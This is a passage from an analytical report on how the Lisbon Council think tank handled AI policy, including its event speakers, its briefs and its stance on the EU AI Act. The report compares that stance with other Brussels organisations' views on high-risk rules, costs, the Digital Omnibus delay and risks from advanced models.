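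The Lisbon Council returned to AI safety in February 2025, with more emphasis on business. It had first announced a roundtable on "upholding safety standards", with Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, as keynote speaker. By the time the roundtable met, its title was "AI Safety in Practice: What Can Pioneering Sectors Teach Us About Safe AI Innovation?" Nikki Pope, Nvidia's head of AI and legal ethics, spoke first, followed by Kilian Gross, head of the AI Office's regulation unit. The Lisbon Council's *Walking the Talk* (2025) also lists guests from Volvo Cars, the European Space Agency and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

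Mimmi Gersbro-Sundler of Novo Nordisk asked for the AI rules to be consistent with existing health regulation, according to the Lisbon Council. This is the most specific request on record from any of these events. It matters to companies that make AI for medical devices because they have to satisfy both sets of rules for the same product. But consistency could mean removing duplicate paperwork or exempting medical products from the AI Act altogether, and it is unclear from her published remark which she wanted.

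The copyright lunch in June 2025 was about how to balance innovation, creativity and territoriality. Quintais opened it by presenting his brief. Gross attended again, as did officials from the EU's intellectual property office and the Commission's culture department, and Alexander Peukert, the source of Quintais's Japan example. The Lisbon Council's *Copyright in the Generative AI Era* (2025) says that rights holders took part, but none of the guests it names represents authors, publishers or musicians. It lists Meta, Google, Spotify and an international library federation. One guest, Caroline De Cock of the advocacy group Coalition4Creativity, praised the Lisbon Council as a place where "nuance is still welcome", and joined it as a senior fellow later that year.

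In September 2025, a year after Draghi's report, the Lisbon Council held a lunch on what Europe still had to do to carry it out. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, opened with his view of technological change and Europe's place in it. Two Commission officials attended, one from its competitiveness task force and one who works on startups, along with the drug makers Roche and Novartis. The Lisbon Council's event page, *Next Gear* (2025), states that Europe "has listened and acted" and cites the planned Digital Omnibus as evidence. The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 22 No.2* (2025) describes progress on Draghi's report as "far from where it should be".

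Ann Mettler, by then a former Commission director-general, said at the lunch that "deployment is the name of the game". She argued that Europe has plenty of organisations that can use AI, even without AI companies that can rival the global leaders. Eurostat's figures partly support her, since adoption has grown quickly without a European equivalent of Google. Her argument is also convenient for Google, which sells AI to those organisations, and it leaves open how much Europe should worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

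The emphasis of the Lisbon Council's events has changed since 2018, but the Council followed Brussels as much as it led. It discussed ethics while the Commission's experts were drafting ethical guidelines, and the AI Act while Parliament was amending it. When it turned to companies' use of AI in December 2024, it noted that the new Commission had made competitiveness central to its agenda. It continued to hold events on regulation, including the copyright lunch. In the first half of 2026, though, while legislators were negotiating the delay to the AI Act, it reported events on startups, children's use of social media, advertising data and digital sovereignty, but none on the Act.

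### What "When Europe Scales" asks of regulation

The Lisbon Council made its most direct statement on regulation and growth outside its AI programme, in *When Europe Scales*, a brief it launched at the April 2025 summit with Stripe. It published the brief under the name Lisbon Council Research rather than an outside author's. The subtitle includes the claim that good regulation "is more important than ever". The Lisbon Council's *How Startups and Scaleups Can Grow a Competitive Online Economy* (2025) lists three themes: a single market designed around growing companies, a hub for talent, and "digital-native regulation".

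The last of these calls for better-designed rules. The German briefing service Tagesspiegel Background covered the brief under a headline saying the EU should copy its technology rules from the financial sector. The Lisbon Council's *Tagesspiegel Background, ‘EU soll ihre Tech-Regeln vom Finanzsektor abschreiben’* (2025) describes the article as about smart regulation that speeds up startups' growth. Finance would be an odd model if the aim were simply to have fewer rules. The Lisbon Council returned to the idea in 2026, when it called "digital-native compliance" essential for reducing startups' administrative burden and published a brief on software that lowers the cost of complying with environmental law.

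Applied to the AI Act, the same idea might let a small credit-scoring company generate much of its technical documentation automatically while keeping the same duties towards loan applicants. That would cut its costs without weakening anyone's protection, but it wouldn't help a company that objects to the duties themselves.

### Who gets to speak first

For 16 of the 21 events, the Lisbon Council names someone who opened the discussion, gave the keynote or made the lead presentation. The table sorts those speakers by employer and counts the Berlin and Amsterdam salons separately.

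| Sector | Events | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Google, including DeepMind (9); Nvidia (1) |
| Public bodies | 3 | OECD, Danish benefits agency, European Parliament |
| Academia | 2 | Quintais, Wareham |
| Other companies | 1 | Analysys Mason |
| Civil society | 0 | |

Google also leads when the count is limited to the nine events where the Lisbon Council states outright that someone opened or kicked off the discussion. At six of them, that person worked for Google. The Science Salon accounts for four of Google's nine events in the table, and without it the company led five events out of 11. The remaining five of the 21 events have no identifiable opener, but Google, Amazon or Nvidia had a speaker or guest at every one.

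The opening speaker can decide which examples and problems the other participants discuss, so the count is good evidence of whose account of AI officials heard first. It is weaker evidence of influence over regulation, because Google opened meetings on ethics, climate, science and competitiveness but none of the three events closest to the AI Act's rules, where Voss, Pope and Quintais spoke first. Some of the invitations also have innocent explanations, since DeepMind is an obvious choice to demonstrate AI tools for science. Google's financial support for the Lisbon Council is another possible explanation, and we can't tell from a guest list which one is right.

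The count also can't show what the Lisbon Council itself thinks, since an organisation can host speakers it disagrees with. The lists name only some of those present, usually the more senior, and the organisation may have held other AI events besides these 21. A critic of Google could have spoken at length at any of its AI events without appearing in the lists.

The absence of civil society groups from the opening slot is harder to explain, because the Lisbon Council does invite them to events on related subjects. The digital-rights organisation Access Now took part in its 2023 lunch on political advertising, and the European consumer organisation BEUC was a key presenter at its 2025 lunch on digital advertising. Either could have opened a discussion of what a bank owes to people its algorithm turns down.

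## How did its stance compare with other Brussels voices?

Other organisations left a much clearer record of their views on the AI Act than the Lisbon Council did. When the Commission opened its White Paper to public comment in February 2020, trade bodies, think tanks and digital-rights groups submitted detailed responses. The Lisbon Council doesn't appear to have published one. Hofheinz wrote his brief almost two years before the White Paper came out, so it isn't a response to it.

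### Was the high-risk test clear?

The Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank that reviews EU proposals, supported the Commission's plan to limit binding rules to high-risk uses. In the cep policy brief *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) argued that extending those rules to low-risk uses could be disproportionate, partly because of the effect on startups. An American company can grow at home first and deal with EU rules when it enters the EU market, while a European one may have to pay for compliance from the start.

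But cep found the definition of high-risk too imprecise. Under the White Paper, a use in a listed sector could count as high-risk if it had a legal effect on a person or company, and cep objected that not every legal effect is serious. For instance, software that renews a hospital's cleaning contracts has a legal effect, but hardly a dangerous one. The Commission also hadn't made clear who would decide such cases.

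DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the trade body for digital technology companies, made a similar complaint in its comments of 12 June. It largely agreed with the risk-based approach, but pointed out in a footnote that the test for high risk was circular, because the test defined a high-risk application as one used in a way that makes significant risks likely. It wanted regulators to consider how likely a harm was as well as how severe, and to count the benefits lost when nobody uses AI. It also wanted to drop "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk, since the term could mean anything from economic loss to emotional distress. A wrongly refused loan causes mostly immaterial damage, so this change would have removed one of the grounds for regulating credit scores.

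DIGITALEUROPE also rejected the Commission's argument that clear rules would speed up adoption. It agreed that small firms need to trust AI before they try it, but said new rules would not build that trust because small firms already find EU compliance a burden. It gave no figures to support this, so in 2020 both positions were plausible but unproven.

Digital-rights groups wanted binding rules to go much further. The *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) from EDRi, a network of these groups, called for an assessment of every AI system's effect on fundamental rights, with the burden of proof on whoever develops or uses it. EDRi also wanted outright bans on some uses, including predictive policing and face recognition in public places. When the Commission asked how important it was to promote AI in the public sector, EDRi gave the lowest possible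 score. Sarah Chander, its senior policy adviser, called for legal "red-lines" in EDRi's *Can the EU make AI trustworthy*, which describes the White Paper's safeguards as crucial but unable to prevent irreparable harm from some uses.

Access Now (2020), another digital-rights organisation, accused the Commission of reversing its priorities by treating trust as a means to more AI. Its experience with the GDPR led it to warn against a rigid split between high and low risk. Under that law, organisations that process personal data decide whether the risk is high enough to require an impact assessment. Access Now feared that AI companies would likewise avoid their duties by ignoring risks.

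Assessing every AI system would burden even the maker of a spam filter, who would have to show that it violates nobody's rights. Access Now partly met this objection by accepting that an assessment might find no risk to reduce, and that further safeguards should depend on the result. Both groups also noticed that EU law did not prohibit discrimination based on financial status, so an algorithm that screens loan applicants, for example, could treat poor people unfairly as a group without breaking anti-discrimination law.

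The final Act's list of high-risk uses is clearer than the White Paper's test, but the Act includes a version of the loophole that Access Now feared. A provider whose system is on the list can avoid most of the duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk and documenting its reasons. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring systems.

The Lisbon Council addressed the Act's design four years after the consultation, in a signed article by Osimo, then its research director, and Wareham, who later led its Copenhagen salon. In the Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Discovery* (2024), they were concerned that the Act could hold back adoption because it focuses on checks before a system reaches the market and does much less about monitoring afterwards. They called the Act's requirements "desirable objectives", particularly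 for high-risk uses, and asked for a balance between the two kinds of control.

Osimo and Wareham's position was milder than DIGITALEUROPE's in 2020. The trade body preferred companies' internal governance to mandatory checks before release. It wanted any new safety checks to apply only in the most dangerous cases, with companies assessing themselves. The cep authors had supported the Commission's idea of repeating the checks after release. Osimo and Wareham shared the trade body's worry about checks before release, but they did not ask legislators to remove them.

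Osimo and Wareham's main example is AlphaFold, which worked better when its designers applied the known laws of chemistry and physics only at the final stage. They argue that part of AI's value therefore lies in letting it follow its own logic, even if nobody fully understands it. This is a good argument about science but a poor guide to lending, because researchers can check a predicted protein structure in a laboratory, while a bank that wrongly refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Monitoring after release can therefore easily miss wrongful refusals, which are the most harmful error.

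Osimo and Wareham also doubt that the Act's research exemption will work well where science and industry overlap. A drug company that wants to turn a research model into a medical product would have reason to share that concern.

### Is regulation what holds Europe back?

Two years later, Wareham (2026) rejected the image of Europe as a "regulatory museum" in *Making European Science Flourish in the AI Age*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council. He wrote that the biggest barriers to using AI in science are arguably fragmented and inconsistent data. He also cited a shortage of computing power.

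His evidence on computing is strong. He cites June 2025 estimates that the United States had 74.5% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of the large groups of chips that train AI models) and the EU only 4.8%. His evidence on data is weaker. He reports that 30% to 40% of EU scientific datasets fully meet the international standard for being easy to find, access, combine and reuse, but his footnote leads to a 2018 study.

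The computing estimate dates from June 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were not yet in force. Its duties for high-risk systems still aren't. The Act therefore can't have caused most of a gap that large, although the prospect of regulation may have put off some investors, and older laws such as the GDPR already applied.

Wareham does object that it is hard to tell which law's duties apply when someone trains a model on a shared European dataset that mixes personal and other data. Small firms in particular experience this as a "significant tax", he writes. He adds that few organisations have the data governance needed to document such datasets to the Act's high-risk standard. He proposes letting an existing EU support centre issue binding interpretations of the overlapping laws. Companies would then have one place to get an answer, though the EU's courts would still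 have the final say on what those laws mean.

The Lisbon Council seems to agree with his diagnosis. In its launch notice, also titled *Making European Science Flourish in the AI Age* (2026), it writes in its own voice that Europe must develop common data spaces, harmonise governance and strengthen public-private cooperation, but it does not call for deregulation.

Wareham's brief builds on the Science Salons, which the Lisbon Council held in partnership with Google DeepMind, and some of its advice would suit DeepMind. He wants data rules to accommodate, and "in many cases prioritise", the circumstances and incentives of private industry. He also wants AI computing centres to account fully for their environmental impact, which a company that runs them would welcome less. The overlap of interests doesn't show that DeepMind influenced the brief. Like Quintais, Wareham discloses the corporate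 connection in his first footnote. It is unclear whether any critic of industry-funded think tanks has named the Lisbon Council.

The Carnegie Endowment, an international think tank with a centre in Brussels, had reached a similar diagnosis in July 2020. Its paper *Europe and AI* described the United States and China as the leaders in AI. The paper listed Europe's needs as a protected research base, governments that adopt AI early, more startups, stronger international links, and better development and use of the technology, but did not include lighter regulation.

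The most concrete dispute about money involved CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had estimated the Act's compliance costs for the Commission. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Laurer, Renda and Yeung of CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this misused their estimate. They had found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system, and only if the company was doing none of the required work already. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If those applications account for the same share of spending, the Act would add at most roughly 1% to 2.5% to the total cost of AI.

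An average like that can hide a heavy burden on particular firms. A startup whose only product is a credit score would face the full 17%, and it would have fewer sales than a large bank to spread the cost over. So cep's worry about startups and CEPS's low estimate for the economy can both be right. CEPS also made its estimate before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models.

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, asked "Is EU AI regulation an obstacle?" at an event on computing infrastructure. Like the Lisbon Council, it put this kind of question mainly to companies. The outside speakers listed in its *How to accelerate investment in sovereign AI computing infrastructure, models and services* came from Accenture, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral.

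Bruegel takes a firmer position on copyright, arguing that the copyright provisions in the code of practice undermine the AI Act's aim of making models less biased. This is plausible, because a model trained only on works whose rightsholders have not opted out is trained on an unrepresentative sample. Bruegel also finds the code's wording on training data so vague that developers can comply with only a short description. Biga's brief for the Lisbon Council defends the opt-out that companies are asked to respect under the code, so on this point the Lisbon Council has published a more favourable view of an EU rule than Bruegel has.

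### Delay, simplify or apply the law?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the AI Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus. Of the Act's main requirements, the proposal delayed only those for high-risk systems.

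The case for delay was mostly practical. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (16 February 2026) called compliance unrealistic while standards, official guidance and national authorities weren't ready. For example, a company that sells credit-scoring software could pay for bias tests and then find that the final standard requires different ones. DIGITALEUROPE criticised the Commission for combining a necessary delay with only modest changes to the rules, and wanted the pause to allow time for "real simplification".

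Later that month, the employers' confederation BusinessEurope said in *The Digital Rulebook at a turning point* (2026) that it was ready to support the Digital Omnibus. Its director general, Markus Beyrer, described the aims as smarter regulation, less burden and more competitiveness.

Days before the Commission proposed the AI delay, 127 civil-society groups and trade unions warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Much of their concern was about data protection changes that the Commission proposed alongside the delay. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, wrote after Parliament's vote in June 2026 that "a delay is not a solution", arguing that an amendment meant to simplify the rules might have made them more complicated.

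Others supported simplification but not everything in the package. *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, calls simplification legitimate and necessary but finds that several of the proposals go beyond cutting paperwork and alter the balance of EU law on privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), Parliament's in-house research department, reported that most stakeholders welcomed the wider digital package, but warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" legislators reached when they first negotiated the laws.

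The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other civil-society groups, recommended in *Digital Omnibus* that the high-risk deadlines depend on when standards are available. This directly addresses DIGITALEUROPE's practical objection. But company experts do much of the writing of the standards, so an open-ended link would let industry postpone its own duties by working slowly. The Commission had proposed a link with final dates as a backstop. Legislators dropped the link and kept the dates, which gives companies certainty about the deadlines even if the standards are late again.

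The Lisbon Council does not appear to have published a position on the delay. It mentioned the planned Omnibus approvingly in September 2025, two months before the Commission published the text. In its newsletter for the first half of 2026, it included the "simplification agenda" in what it calls the Commission's ambitious programme for startups. In *Sovereignty in Practice* (May 2026), the Lisbon Council asked whether it was time to move beyond "form-based regulatory compliance" and concentrate on building attractive services.

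These remarks put the organisation among the supporters of simpler rules, alongside BusinessEurope and Renaissance Numérique. They don't show whether it thought people applying for bank loans should wait until December 2027 for the Act's protection. It also doesn't seem to have said how strictly the Commission should enforce the rules for general-purpose models, although Quintais warned of possible fines over training abroad.

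### Severe risks from advanced models

The Lisbon Council differs most from some other Brussels groups on severe risks from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack or escaping human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, argued as early as 2021 that the AI Act should cover general-purpose systems. The 2020 responses from cep, DIGITALEUROPE and the digital-rights groups focused on particular uses of AI, which is unsurprising because they were written more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

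The Lisbon Council has used the term "AI safety" mainly to refer to lessons from industries that already use AI, as at its February 2025 roundtable. Carmakers, for example, have long experience of testing brakes and know what a brake failure looks like. That experience is less helpful with a general-purpose model, because its developers can't list in advance everything it might do.

World leaders met in Paris the same month for a summit on AI. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, asked in *The Paris Summit* whether this was goodbye to global AI safety. The paper traced the subject back through the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, where ten countries and the EU had promised to create safety institutes. The EU gave that role to its AI Office. The paper dealt with international cooperation on advanced models, which the Lisbon Council's AI briefs leave aside.

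The contrast is sharpest over RAISE, the EU initiative for AI in science. Wareham wants it to harmonise data standards, train data specialists and certify organisations that supply scientific data. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that works on emerging technologies, wants RAISE to help make AI models trustworthy. It estimates that the AI industry spends about 2% of its research and development budget on safety, compared with 50% to 90% in other industries. The 50% to 90% range probably depends on a broad definition of safety work that includes drug trials, which also test whether a medicine works.

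The Centre for Future Generations argues that more reliable models would speed up adoption, because manufacturers and drug companies won't use systems they can't trust. The Commission also argued in 2020 that trust would speed up adoption, but it relied on legal duties rather than research to create that trust. Adoption has grown rapidly since 2023, so many companies aren't waiting for more reliable models, though those with the most to lose from a failure may be.
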